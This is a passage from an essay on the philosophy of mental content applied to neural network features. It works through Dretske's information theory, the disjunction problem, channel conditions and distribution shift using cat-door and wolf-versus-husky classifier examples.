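# What fixes the content of a neural network feature: training data, deployment inputs or the world

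## Information, content and error in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find a unit, or a combination of units, whose value rises and falls with some recognisable property of the input. They call this a feature, and usually say that it detects or represents the property. A feature's content is what it represents as being so, for example that there is a dog in the picture. This content can be false. If a feature represents that there is a dog but is active when the picture shows only a fox, it misrepresents the picture.

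Philosophers of mind asked what gives an internal state its content long before anyone asked this about neural networks. One family of answers holds that a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it in some suitable way, which the theory must then specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave a much fuller version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which borrows its central notion from communications engineering. On his account, what a signal indicates depends on background circumstances. Anyone who says what a feature represents must therefore say whether the relevant circumstances are those in which the network learned, those in which people use it, or those of the world at large.

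### A classifier in a cat door

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical detector that its makers train on many pictures of cats and dogs, build into a door that lets only cats in, and never change again. The door's camera delivers each picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Every unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and, in a very common design, replaces a negative total with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, up to a last layer that gives one score for "cat" and one for "dog". The weights stay the same from picture to picture, but the results, which engineers call activations, differ.

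Two weights can be enough to detect a simple feature. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write out every number in a tiny network. One of its units has a weight of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so its activation is max(0, x₁ − x₂). With inputs of 5 and 3 it is 2; with 3 and 5 it is 0. Their example concerns logic, not pictures, but suppose x₁ and x₂ were the brightness of two neighbouring points. The unit would then be active whenever the first point was brighter than the second, so it would be a very small edge detector. Real image classifiers seem to build up from pieces like this. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a classifier trained on raw pixels may develop early layers that respond to edges and later ones that respond to parts of objects.

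Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a component of the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and what it represents the content. To avoid confusion, "feature" here means the component. A feature may be a single unit or a direction in the network's activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of many units' activations (for example, 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another). Many researchers now suspect that large networks encode most information in directions, and that each unit contributes to several of them.

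Nobody writes down a rule for telling dogs from cats. The weights usually start out random, and a training program adjusts them by gradient descent. It runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and computes the loss, a number that is larger the worse the scores fit the labels. For each weight it then works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

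$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here L is the average loss on the batch and η sets the step size. After many batches, the scores are mostly right, and units in the middle layers have come to respond to different things. Suppose one of them, unit 7, is strongly active for the training pictures of dogs and inactive for those of cats. The neutral name avoids assuming that the unit represents dogs.

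Deployment is the use of the network after training. In the cat door, the weights no longer change, but the pictures do, because nobody selects who walks up to the door. A difference between training inputs and deployment inputs is called a distribution shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* call this a domain shift. They distinguish it from a subpopulation shift, in which the same kinds of thing appear in new proportions, as when half dogs and half cats becomes nine dogs to one cat. Properties that occurred together in training can also occur separately in deployment. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine, which had drawn every roadside with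 the same simple texture. The detector learned to recognize the texture and was useless in a real car.

For the cat door the shift is simpler. The training pictures showed cats and dogs, and the garden also has foxes in it.

### What a signal carries

Dretske's definition of information is strict. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates it, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

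$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

Here s is the part of the world that the signal is about, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. The second condition excludes anything that was already certain given k alone.

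Dretske's chess example shows the role of k, what the receiver already knows. A player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that other pieces occupy all but one of the remaining squares it could have moved to, the message carries the information that the knight is on that one, but it doesn't carry this information for someone without that knowledge. A network layer has no such knowledge, but Dretske holds that information (perhaps less of it) flows even without a receiver that knows anything, so one can leave k empty for unit 7.

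Dretske has three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 rather than a more realistic-looking threshold such as 0.9. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal that gave a probability of 0.91 to s being F and 0.91 to s being G would carry both pieces of information, but it might not carry the information that s is F and G, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If 94 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, a person who draws one without looking does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that she has the information that it is.

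The probability must also come from a lawful dependence. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not about that of a room across town that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would have been the same whatever the temperature there.

Information defined this way cannot be false, because if the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1, then s is F. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about natural meaning. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she does have measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well.

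Thoughts, like sentences, can be false. Dretske gives the example of a map, on which a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place even if there is none. Information cannot be false, so a theory that explains content in terms of information must also explain how content can be false. Dretske's answer is that an internal state acquires its content during a learning period and can go wrong afterwards.

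Content is also narrower than information. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Likewise, if unit 7 carries the information that there is a dog at the door, it carries the information that there is an animal there, but someone who says that the unit represents a dog means something more definite. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find the same excess of information in the visual cortex, where certain cells respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Judged by information alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once.

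### The dog and the fox

Suppose a fox comes to the cat door at dusk. It has a pointed muzzle and is about the size of a small dog, and it strongly activates unit 7. It is natural to say that the network has mistaken the fox for a dog, but this assumes that unit 7 represents dogs, and it is surprisingly hard to say what makes that so.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who broadly favoured causal theories, gave the classic statement of the disjunction problem in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). The paper begins with the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever its occurrences reliably correlate with. If dogs cause the state, it represents dogs, and an occurrence with some other cause, which Fodor calls "wild", is an error. But if foxes cause the state too, it correlates better with the presence of a dog or a fox than with the presence of a dog, so by the theory's own standard it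 represents dog-or-fox. When a fox at the door causes the state at dusk, the state is therefore not in error. The same argument applies to any other cause, so the theory leaves no room for error.

Dretske's definition gives the same result, because it requires the probability of a dog, given the activation, to be 1. Suppose that of every hundred visits that activate unit 7, dogs make 97 and foxes make 3. The probability is then 0.97, so the activation does not carry the information that there is a dog, even on the 97 visits when there is one. It carries the information that there is a dog or a fox. Treating the absence of foxes as part of the fixed background, among what Dretske calls channel conditions, would restore the information about dogs, but that choice needs a justification.

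Other causes raise versions of the same problem. A pattern of pixels lies between the dog and unit 7, and the unit correlates with the pattern at least as well as with the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such intermediate causes, which for a brain include the image on the retina, along with a microelectrode that might trigger a "dog" state directly. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in networks, overwriting an activation with a value of their choosing to see what follows. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, observes that some things other than cats cause the mental symbol for cats and that some cats fail to cause it. If unit 7 stays inactive for a black dog at night, one could explain that failure away too by narrowing the unit's supposed content to "dog in good light".

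Comparing networks with one another does not help either. A popular method checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren argue that this kind of agreement does not solve the disjunction problem. Two classifiers that both group foxes with dogs will agree equally well whether each represents dogs and is wrong about foxes, or each represents dog-or-fox and makes no error.

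The training labels settle by convention what the final score for "dog" means, since somebody wrote "dog" under the training pictures. They don't settle what unit 7 represents, because nobody attached a label to it, and its activation feeds into the scores through further weights. What the door does next doesn't settle it either. The door stays shut for the fox, as its owner would wish, whether the unit represents a dog (falsely), a dog or a fox (truly), or something that is not a cat (truly).

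Baker and colleagues make a similar case about the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If we treat the region only as a carrier of information, it represents faces-or-face-like-objects and makes no mistake about the outlet. We can call the response a mistake only if we add a further claim, such as that faces are what matter to the person. Proposals for what to add differ widely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on any of them.

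### Which inputs count

The problem is sharper for a trained network than for a brain, because training and use are often separate episodes with separate inputs. During training, unit 7 was active for dogs and for nothing else in the data. In use at the door, it is active for dogs and foxes. The weights are the same in both settings, and an engineer who recorded every activation when the fox appeared would still not know whether the unit's response was an error, because that depends on which range of things fixes what the unit represents.

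On one view, training fixes a feature's content, so the feature represents what its activity correlated with, or what made it worth keeping, during training. On a second view, deployment fixes the content, so the feature represents what its activity correlates with among the inputs the network now receives. On a third, content depends on how the feature's activity relates to the world in general, including things that have never appeared in the training data or in users' inputs.

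## What must be held fixed for a signal to carry information

Choosing training, deployment or the wider world as what fixes a feature's content involves choosing a set of background circumstances. Dretske's theory requires this choice because it defines information using the probability that s is F, given the signal, and this probability has no value until someone specifies what can vary and what stays constant.

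### The spring in the meter

Dretske's own example is a measuring instrument whose pointer moves along a calibrated scale and carries information about some quantity, such as voltage. A communications engineer would readily describe this as a channel without noise. But the spring behind the pointer could weaken, break or start to fluctuate in elasticity, the electrical resistance of the leads could change, or a prankster or a god could interfere. The pointer might then read 5 volts when the voltage was 4. If such cases have any probability above 0, the probability that the voltage is 5 given that reading is below 1, so the reading does not carry the information that the voltage is 5.

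Dretske excludes these cases from the calculation. He argues that communication theory applies only within a framework of fixed, stable conditions, against which one can measure how other things vary together. He calls this framework the channel conditions and sets the probability of a change in them at 0. He knows that springs break, but his point is about how to do the calculation, and he compares it with how we use the word "empty". Just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if dust, molecules and radiation all counted as things, everything would be noise if every logical possibility counted as a possibility.

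Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, writes B for this background, so that the requirement becomes

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, B) = 1$$

B must hold, but unlike k, the receiver's prior knowledge, nobody has to know that it does. The probability that a new battery is defective is above 0, but if the batteries in this instrument are working, that probability doesn't count against its readings. Likewise, somebody could have put a hallucinogen in a shopper's coffee, but if nobody did, the shopper's view of the bananas in the grocery store carries the information that they are bananas.

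Philosophers who study knowledge call the excluded possibilities irrelevant alternatives. On this view, to know something you have to be able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, but not every conceivable one. In one of Dretske's examples, Herman, a normal adult watching a football game, could conceivably be hallucinating all of it, but this doesn't stop the information about the game from reaching him. In another, someone sees Jimmy come through the door, but Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early in the afternoon. As long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility, the sight does not carry the information that it is Jimmy. So an improbable alternative can still be relevant. Its relevance seems to depend on whether the world, as things stand, contains a way for it to happen. This is only a rough guide, since springs do break, and that possibility can still be irrelevant.

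In a garden that foxes visit, the fox at the cat door is more like Johnny than like the broken spring. On an island that has never had foxes, their absence looks about as stable as the spring, and one could reasonably put it into B. Unit 7 would then carry the information that there is a dog at the door when the network runs on the island, but not when it runs on the mainland with the same weights. The absence of foxes from the training pictures is harder to classify. Somebody chose pictures of cats and dogs, and that choice was completely stable during training but did not constrain what the network would see afterwards. Text models raise the same question about the earlier part of a conversation, which one can treat as a fixed condition or as something that varies.

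There is a further choice about how much to count as one channel. Dretske describes eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the chosen person's name. Eight equally likely outcomes reduced to one amount to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information generated at the source. The amount that reaches the employer is

$$I_{\text{transmitted}} = I_{\text{generated}} - E$$

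where E, the equivocation, is the average uncertainty about the source that remains once the signal has arrived. With honest memos E is 0 and all 3 bits get through. Suppose, though, that the employees worry about Barbara's health and secretly agree to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. A memo naming Herman now leaves two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Such memos arrive in 2 cases out of 8, so E is 0.25 and the channel transmits 2.75 bits.

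Given a memo that names Nancy, the probability that the lot fell on her is 1. Judged as an individual signal, the memo carries all the information the employer needs, but it arrived over a channel that sometimes misleads. In 1981 Dretske judged by the individual signal. In the later essay he declines to take sides, and he adds the case of a meter that is perfectly accurate below 100 and erratic above it. People disagree about whether a trusting user, who would have believed a reading of 104 just as readily, can learn from a reading of 84 that the value is 84. A classifier that sorts daylight pictures perfectly and is erratic at night presents the same problem. Whether its activation at noon carries the information that there is a dog depends on whether night-time conditions count as part of the channel.

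### Whether the choice makes information depend on interests

Dretske concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what may count as stable enough to be a channel condition. He replies that our concept of knowledge has the same element, so finding it in information is no objection to explaining knowledge by information. This seems right as far as it goes, because if people's willingness to say "she knows it's Jimmy" shifts with the possibilities they take seriously, a theory's verdicts about knowledge ought to shift in the same cases.

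The cognitive scientist Nick Chater points out in *Information and Information Processing* (1989) that a voltmeter that works 95% of the time can be described in two ways. One can presuppose that it is working, in which case its readings are correct with probability 1, or include the failures, in which case the probability is 0.95. Either description is legitimate. The number of possible states is also a matter of choice. A coin toss generates 1 bit if only heads and tails count, and much more if the place where the coin lands counts too. The amount of information therefore depends on the description chosen, whereas a coin's mass is the same whether a physicist treats the coin as a point or as a disc.

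Chater rejects the idea that a single complete description of the situation, with all its states and probabilities, could settle what information is really there. He thinks the idea seems plausible because people slide from talking about objects to talking about sources. A coin is an object and has its properties whatever anyone is interested in, but a source is a set of states with probabilities attached, and one coin can supply many such sets. A claim that a signal carries a piece of information is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the set.

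Information can depend on which conditions are held fixed without being subjective. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, quotes Dretske's 1988 comparison with a person's weight, which is lower on the moon than on Earth but isn't subjective. Once the conditions are specified, the probability is fixed, and everyone can be wrong about it. This assumes that probabilities are objective. Dretske notes that if they are instead someone's degrees of confidence, two people can both speak truly when one asserts and the other denies that a third person knows something. He prefers the objective reading but calls it optional. For trained networks, objective frequencies are fairly easy to get, because a training set is a finite list that anyone with access can count, but counting doesn't settle which list to use.

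So interests affect only the choice of which conditions to hold fixed. This is harmless for a voltmeter, because its users know what they want to measure and keep it in repair. It is a problem for a theory of content, which is supposed to explain how a state can be about something without assuming an interpreter who already takes it to be about that thing. If foxes are irrelevant to unit 7 only because a researcher is interested in dogs, then unit 7 represents dogs only because of that interest. To avoid this, a defender of Dretske needs something in the network's own situation, such as its history or use, to determine the conditions.

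### Less than certainty

Even with the conditions settled, real signals rarely reach a probability of 1. This is Suppes's central objection in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book. When a lawyer is on holiday and his office has his travel plans, people naturally say that the office has information about where he is, though they can conclude only that he is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast. A reviewer of the book had illustrated Dretske's definition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that an alpha ray was emitted. Suppes replies that no counter in a complicated real experiment is 100% efficient. Physicists expect some false alarms and misses, and he thinks it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information.

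Suppes also objects to the example of a boiler attendant who, according to Dretske, knows the pressure from the gauge. He says the attendant can know at most what the gauge reads. Physicists have had a theory of error since the eighteenth century, and they report a standard error with each measurement because some errors have no cause that anyone can identify and remove. Fixing the channel conditions B rules out broken springs and defective batteries, but it can't rule out these errors, because they occur even when nothing in the instrument is malfunctioning.

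Scarantino makes a similar point about a doorbell. Dretske treats sound wiring and the absence of a button-pressing demon as channel conditions, and perhaps we should grant him both. But children who press the button and run away are an ordinary part of life with doorbells, so the probability that a visitor is at the door, given the ring, is below 1. The foxes that come to the cat door are much more like these children than like the demon.

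One of Dretske's three reasons for requiring a probability of 1 is that a signal could otherwise carry two pieces of information but not their conjunction. Suppes sees nothing wrong with that. The more pieces of uncertain evidence a conclusion rests on, the less we trust it, which is a standard fact about probability.

The worry about chains of signals rests on what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy should lose nothing. Suppes answers that copies do degrade, and that people expect this and allow for it. If each step in a chain is right with probability 0.91 and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.83 after two steps and 0.39 after ten. This kind of loss is not a concern in the cat door's network, because the same picture always produces the same activations. Nearly all the uncertainty about the animal arises because different animals can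 produce pictures that activate a unit equally.

The remaining reason, which Suppes doesn't answer, is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. It is probably the best of the three. Dretske himself recognises the problem in two cases that suggest opposite answers. If a memo naming Herman makes it 99% probable that the lot fell on Herman, it seems harsh to say that the employer can't know, and raising the figure to 99.99% doesn't change the verdict. But if a ball is drawn unseen from a bag, most people would deny that you know its colour when the probability is 99%, just as they would at 94%.

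The obvious way out is to have no threshold. Scarantino separates two quantities that Dretske's definition runs together. The overall support that a signal r gives to s being F is P(s is F | r, d), where d stands for background data. The incremental information is the change from P(s is F | d), which one can measure as

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, d)}{P(s \text{ is } F \mid d)}$$

A signal carries incremental information about s being F whenever it changes the probability that s is F. If it lowers that probability, it counts against s being F. Dretske requires the signal to raise the probability to 1, whereas Scarantino requires only that the signal change it. Scarantino's definition covers most of what biologists and psychologists call information, including what alarm calls, frowns and tracks in the snow carry.

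If a signal carries information by raising the probability of a state of affairs, it can carry information about one that doesn't obtain. Scarantino accepts this. When a vervet monkey gives an eagle alarm and there is no eagle, the call still makes an eagle more probable than it was, so the information it carries isn't false. Dretske's strict definition rules out false information because the signal guarantees the fact. The probabilistic definition also rules it out, because a raised probability is compatible with either outcome. Relaxing the standard therefore makes information plentiful but leaves misrepresentation as unexplained as before.

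### Wolves, huskies and snow

A worked example shows how much depends on the background. Suppose that a network sorts pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, and that one of its features, A, fires for 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. ("Fires" means that the activation exceeds some cut-off. Real activations come in degrees, so the cut-off is already a choice of states of the kind Chater describes.) If half the pictures show wolves, Bayes' rule gives

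$$P(\text{wolf} \mid A \text{ fires}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.95$$

To find out how much information feature A transmits on average, start with the uncertainty at the source. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p this is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and H(0.5) is 1 bit. When A fires, the probability of a wolf is 0.95, and when it doesn't, the probability is 0.05. Either way the remaining uncertainty is H(0.95) = 0.29 bits. That is the equivocation, so A transmits 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Engineers call this quantity the mutual information between the animal and the feature.

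Now move the network to a place where only 1% of the pictures show wolves. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 show wolves and 9,900 show huskies. Feature A still fires for 95% of the wolves, which is 95 pictures, and for 5% of the huskies, which is 495. So A fires 590 times, and

$$P(\text{wolf} \mid A \text{ fires}) = \frac{95}{590} = 0.16$$

Five out of six firings now occur on pictures of huskies. The source generates only H(0.01) = 0.081 bits. The feature fires on 5.9% of the pictures, and after a firing the uncertainty is H(0.16), about 0.64 bits. After a non-firing it is less than 0.01 bits, because only 5 of the other 9,410 pictures show wolves. The weighted average uncertainty is 0.044 bits, so the feature transmits 0.081 − 0.044 = 0.037, or about 0.04 bits.

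Feature B is different. It fires exactly when there is snow in the picture, whatever the animal. In the training pictures there is snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies, and half the pictures show wolves. The arithmetic is therefore the same as for A in the first case: the probability of a wolf given that B fires is 0.95, and B transmits 0.71 bits. In use, half the pictures still show wolves, but there is now snow behind half of the wolves and half of the huskies:

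$$P(\text{wolf} \mid B \text{ fires}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.50$$

The probability of a wolf is still 0.5 after the feature fires. The equivocation is the full 1 bit, so B transmits no information about the animal.

| Case | P(wolf) | P(wolf given firing) | Bits generated | Equivocation | Bits transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, half wolves | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
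| A, 1% wolves | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B, training | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| B, in use | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Feature A responds to each kind of animal just as it did before, so the drop in mutual information doesn't show that it got much worse. The mutual information fell mostly because there was less uncertainty to remove. When 99 animals in 100 are huskies, even a perfect wolf detector would transmit only 0.08 bits on average. Scarantino's measure for a single signal goes up. With half wolves, a firing of A multiplies the probability of a wolf by 1.9, which is 0.93 bits of incremental information. With 1% wolves, it multiplies the probability by 16, which is 4 bits. So the probability of a wolf given a firing and the mutual information suggest that A has become less informative about wolves, while the incremental measure suggests that it has become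 more so. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, so reporting only one involves a choice about what to measure.

The change in feature B is much easier to miss. Half the pictures had snow in them during training, and half do in use. The same is true of wolves. An engineer who logged how often B fires, or how often wolves appear, would notice no change. Only a record of both for each picture would show that B's firing no longer tracks the presence of wolves.

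By Dretske's strict standard, neither feature carries the information that there is a wolf in any row of the table, because neither feature's firing makes the probability of a wolf 1. Feature B does carry the information that there is snow, both in training and in use. Treating the absence of huskies on snow as a channel condition during training would raise the probability of a wolf to 1 when B fires, but it would mean ignoring an alternative that occurs in one firing out of twenty.

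Suppose instead that the people who collected the pictures had removed every husky on snow and every wolf not on snow. Snow and wolves would then be perfectly correlated in training, but B still might not carry the information that a wolf is present. Dretske considers a domain in which all spheres happen to be plastic. He says a state can carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, as long as no law connects the two, because the state depends on the shape and not on the material. By the same reasoning, B depends on snow, and a perfect correlation created by deleting pictures would not make it a wolf signal. The roadside detector that learned a game engine's texture had found a correlation of this sort.

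Strictness looks like an advantage here, but Scarantino knowingly gives it up by letting accidental correlations carry information too. If all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver, then relative to that fact, learning that a coin is in his pocket carries the information that it is silver, even though nobody could count on the correlation lasting. On this view, during training B carried information about wolves, but it no longer does.

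A feature may carry no information about wolves even if a wolf is present in 95% of its firings. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* distinguishes how often two things coincide from whether one makes the other more probable. If 95% of the animals in a place were wolves, a feature that fired at random there would also have a wolf in front of it in 95% of its firings. It would carry no information because the probability of a wolf would be 0.95 whether it fired or not.

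### Which cases to count

All of these figures are relative to a population of pictures, which the example stipulated. For a real signal, something else has to fix the population. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who works on biological theories of content, developed her notion of local information partly in answer to this problem. In *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001), she argues that most of what an animal needs to know about its environment isn't available as information in Dretske's original sense, and proposes a softer notion. In her later work, the correlation between a sign and what it signifies has to hold only within a domain. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes her example of tracks that are natural signs of quail in one area but of pheasants in a neighbouring area, where pheasants make the same tracks.

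According to Stegmann, Millikan also requires that the correlation persist within the domain for a reason, such as one thing causing the other or both having parallel causes. It must also be strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann stresses that this influence must already have happened. On this reading, tracks made by quail are signs of quail only if some creature has already come to use them. Local information is therefore a relation between a sign, what it is a sign of, and a user with a history of selection or learning.

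For a network, the past tense rules out correlations that exist only among the images seen in deployment, which can't have influenced the weights because the weights no longer change. The snow behind the training wolves presumably did influence them, so the correlation between snow and wolves is of the right kind, provided that it held for a reason (wolves do live in snowy places) and wasn't just a habit of the photographers. When the network moves to a setting where snow and wolves are unrelated, feature B has left its domain, like a quail hunter who walks into the pheasants' wood.

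Setting the boundaries of a domain raises what statisticians call the reference-class problem: a single case belongs to many classes, the frequency differs from class to class, and nothing about the case determines which one to use. The standard example in this literature is magnetic bacteria. Scarantino describes species that carry tiny magnets and swim along the lines of the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, those that head for magnetic north swim down towards the bottom of the sea, where the water has the lower oxygen level they need. In the southern hemisphere the same heading would take them up. So the probability that a particular bacterium's magnets point towards less oxygen depends on whether one counts only northern bacteria or all the bacteria in the ocean. Millikan adds that nothing prevents someone from drawing a star-shaped region around the bacterium and counting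 only there.

Feature A has the same difficulty. When A fired, the probability that the picture showed a wolf was 0.95 in training and 0.16 in use. Pooling the two sets gives a probability that depends on how many pictures come from each. If there were 10,000 pictures in training and 10,000 so far in use, A has fired for 4,845 wolves and 745 huskies, and the pooled probability is 0.87. After a million pictures in use, it is 0.22, although the feature hasn't changed. There is no better reason to treat one of these four figures than another as what A's firing really indicates.

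In a review of Millikan's 2004 book, Shea asks which domain to count in. He considers settling this by asking which instances of the sign its user would be inclined to act on, but thinks that would involve some tricky counterfactuals. His own definition, as Stegmann quotes it, refers to one thing raising the chance of another "within some spatio-temporal domain", but doesn't specify which. According to Scarantino, Millikan objected that this captures nothing definite.

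Millikan later answered this, in *Natural Signs*, by tying the relevant class to the user. She treats natural information as an affordance, something the environment offers to a particular kind of animal, as a branch offers a perch to a bird. That class then consists of the cases that the animal or its species samples. Scarantino finds this insightful but would generalise it, making information relative to whatever background data the user has, including data that aren't frequencies. Both proposals give up one of Dretske's main ambitions for information, that it should exist independently of any possible user.

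This may well work for bacteria, which mostly live in the same seas their ancestors evolved in. A trained network, however, has sampled one population during training and another since, so "the cases it samples" could mean either or both. If Scarantino's version favours either, it favours the training population. The closest thing the layers after feature A have to background data is their own weights, which reflect training data in which half the animals were wolves.

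The strict standard has the same problem, because a probability of 1 is also relative to a class of cases, and choosing the channel conditions means choosing that class. Scarantino notes that Dretske sometimes interpreted his definition as requiring a law of nature that rules out the signal whenever s is not F. A law holds everywhere, so this reading doesn't depend on a class, but it implies that almost nothing carries information. For example, no law of nature prevents a good stuffed wolf from producing the same pixels as a live one.

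### Changes of source and changes of channel

Engineers sort distribution shifts by which probabilities change, where x is a picture and y is its label. In label shift, the proportions of the labels, P(y), change, but the distribution of pictures within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. In covariate shift, the frequencies of the pictures, P(x), change, but the probability of each label for a given picture, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, often because people have redefined the category.

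Dretske instead distinguishes the source, whose states each have a probability, from the channel that links the source to the signal. If the source is the animal, the channel includes everything between the animal and the activation: the usual surroundings, the light, the camera and the weights.

Label shift changes the source but not the channel. When wolves went from half of the pictures to 1%, A still fired for 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies. Because these rates stayed fixed, an engineer can correct for the shift without labelling any new pictures. A fires in 5.9% of the new pictures, so if p is the share of wolves, then 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.059, which gives p = 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.16 that a new picture shows a wolf when A fires.

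If the source is the animal, the change in feature B is a change of channel. The share of wolves stayed at one half, but B went from firing for 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies to firing for half of each. The same correction would fail here without warning. Because B fires in half of the new pictures, the equation gives p = 0.5, which happens to be the correct share of wolves. Bayes' rule with the old firing rates then gives a 0.95 probability that a picture in which B fires shows a wolf, when the true probability is 0.5.

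The term "covariate shift" covers both pure changes of source and pure changes of channel. Suppose that each picture determines which animal it shows. A picture of a husky on snow remains a picture of a husky however common such pictures become, so P(y | x) stays the same, and what happened to feature B was a covariate shift. A picture of a husky also remains a picture of a husky when wolves become rare, so what happened to feature A was both a covariate shift and a label shift. Whether the term applies also depends on what x is. If x is just the presence of snow, and not the whole picture, P(wolf | snow) fell from 0.95 to 0.50, and the same event was a concept shift.

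Concept shift covers at least two situations. In the first, a registry decides to count wolf-dog hybrids as wolves. The animals, the camera and the weights stay the same, but people now draw the line between the states of the source in a different place. On Chater's view this would be a new idealisation, not a change in the old source or the old channel. In the second, breeders produce huskies that look so much like wolves that a picture that used to be certain evidence of a wolf no longer is. P(y | x) changes here too, but this time because the world and the channel have changed.

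The sorting also assumes that we already know what the source is. If the source is the picture, the channel consists of the network's weights, which stay the same until somebody retrains it, so every shift in deployment is a change of source. If the source is the snow, neither the source nor the channel has changed for B, because half of the pictures had snow both in training and in use, and B fires exactly when there is snow. Whether the new surroundings broke B's channel therefore depends on whether B is about wolves or about snow.

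## The learning period as the time when content is fixed

If feature B is about snow and not about wolves, something other than a researcher's interests must make it so. An obvious proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it under normal conditions, so a cause that triggers it only in abnormal conditions produces an error. Dennis Stampe proposed a theory of this kind in 1977. Dretske's appeal to a learning period is easier to understand after seeing where this simpler theory fails.

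### Normal conditions

Stampe's example is a tree stump. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean that the tree was twelve years old when it died. Fodor quotes Stampe's list of things that could make the number of rings differ from the tree's age, including drought years, an army of borers and an evil tree demon. On Stampe's theory, the rings still represent the tree's age in such cases, but represent it incorrectly.

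This seems to help with the cat door. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normal conditions for a human observer might include good light, a suitable distance and angle, and few obstructions. If only dogs activate unit 7 in such conditions, then the unit represents dogs, and its response to the fox at dusk is an error because dusk is not a normal condition.

Fodor doubts that this follows, in an objection set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if unit 7 represents dogs in good light, it responds to both dogs and foxes at dusk. We could say that at dusk it still means "dog" and is wrong about the fox, but we could just as well say that it means "dog or fox" and is right. The theory determines only what the unit would have represented if the light had been good. Similarly, Fodor argues, tree rings made by borers would have represented the tree's age if they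 had grown in the ordinary way, but it doesn't follow that they actually represent its age, and they might just as well represent the damage.

We also have to specify which conditions are normal. Fodor compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays fixed, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays fixed. Nothing makes one of these the thing represented and the other a background condition. A thermometer also depends on background conditions, such as a vacuum in the tube, but we know what it represents because people make thermometers to measure temperature. Fodor concludes that we can tell normal conditions from the rest only where a thing has a purpose. The cat door has a purpose, but its makers gave unit 7 no particular purpose. We also can't identify normal conditions by counting which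 ones are usual, since the training photographs may mostly show animals in daylight while most visitors come to the door at dusk.

### How a state comes to mean "bird"

Dretske's reason for preferring one set of conditions is that the state acquired its job in them. He starts with blue ink on a map, which means water even where there is none, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water and a misplaced patch still belongs to the type of symbol that has this job.

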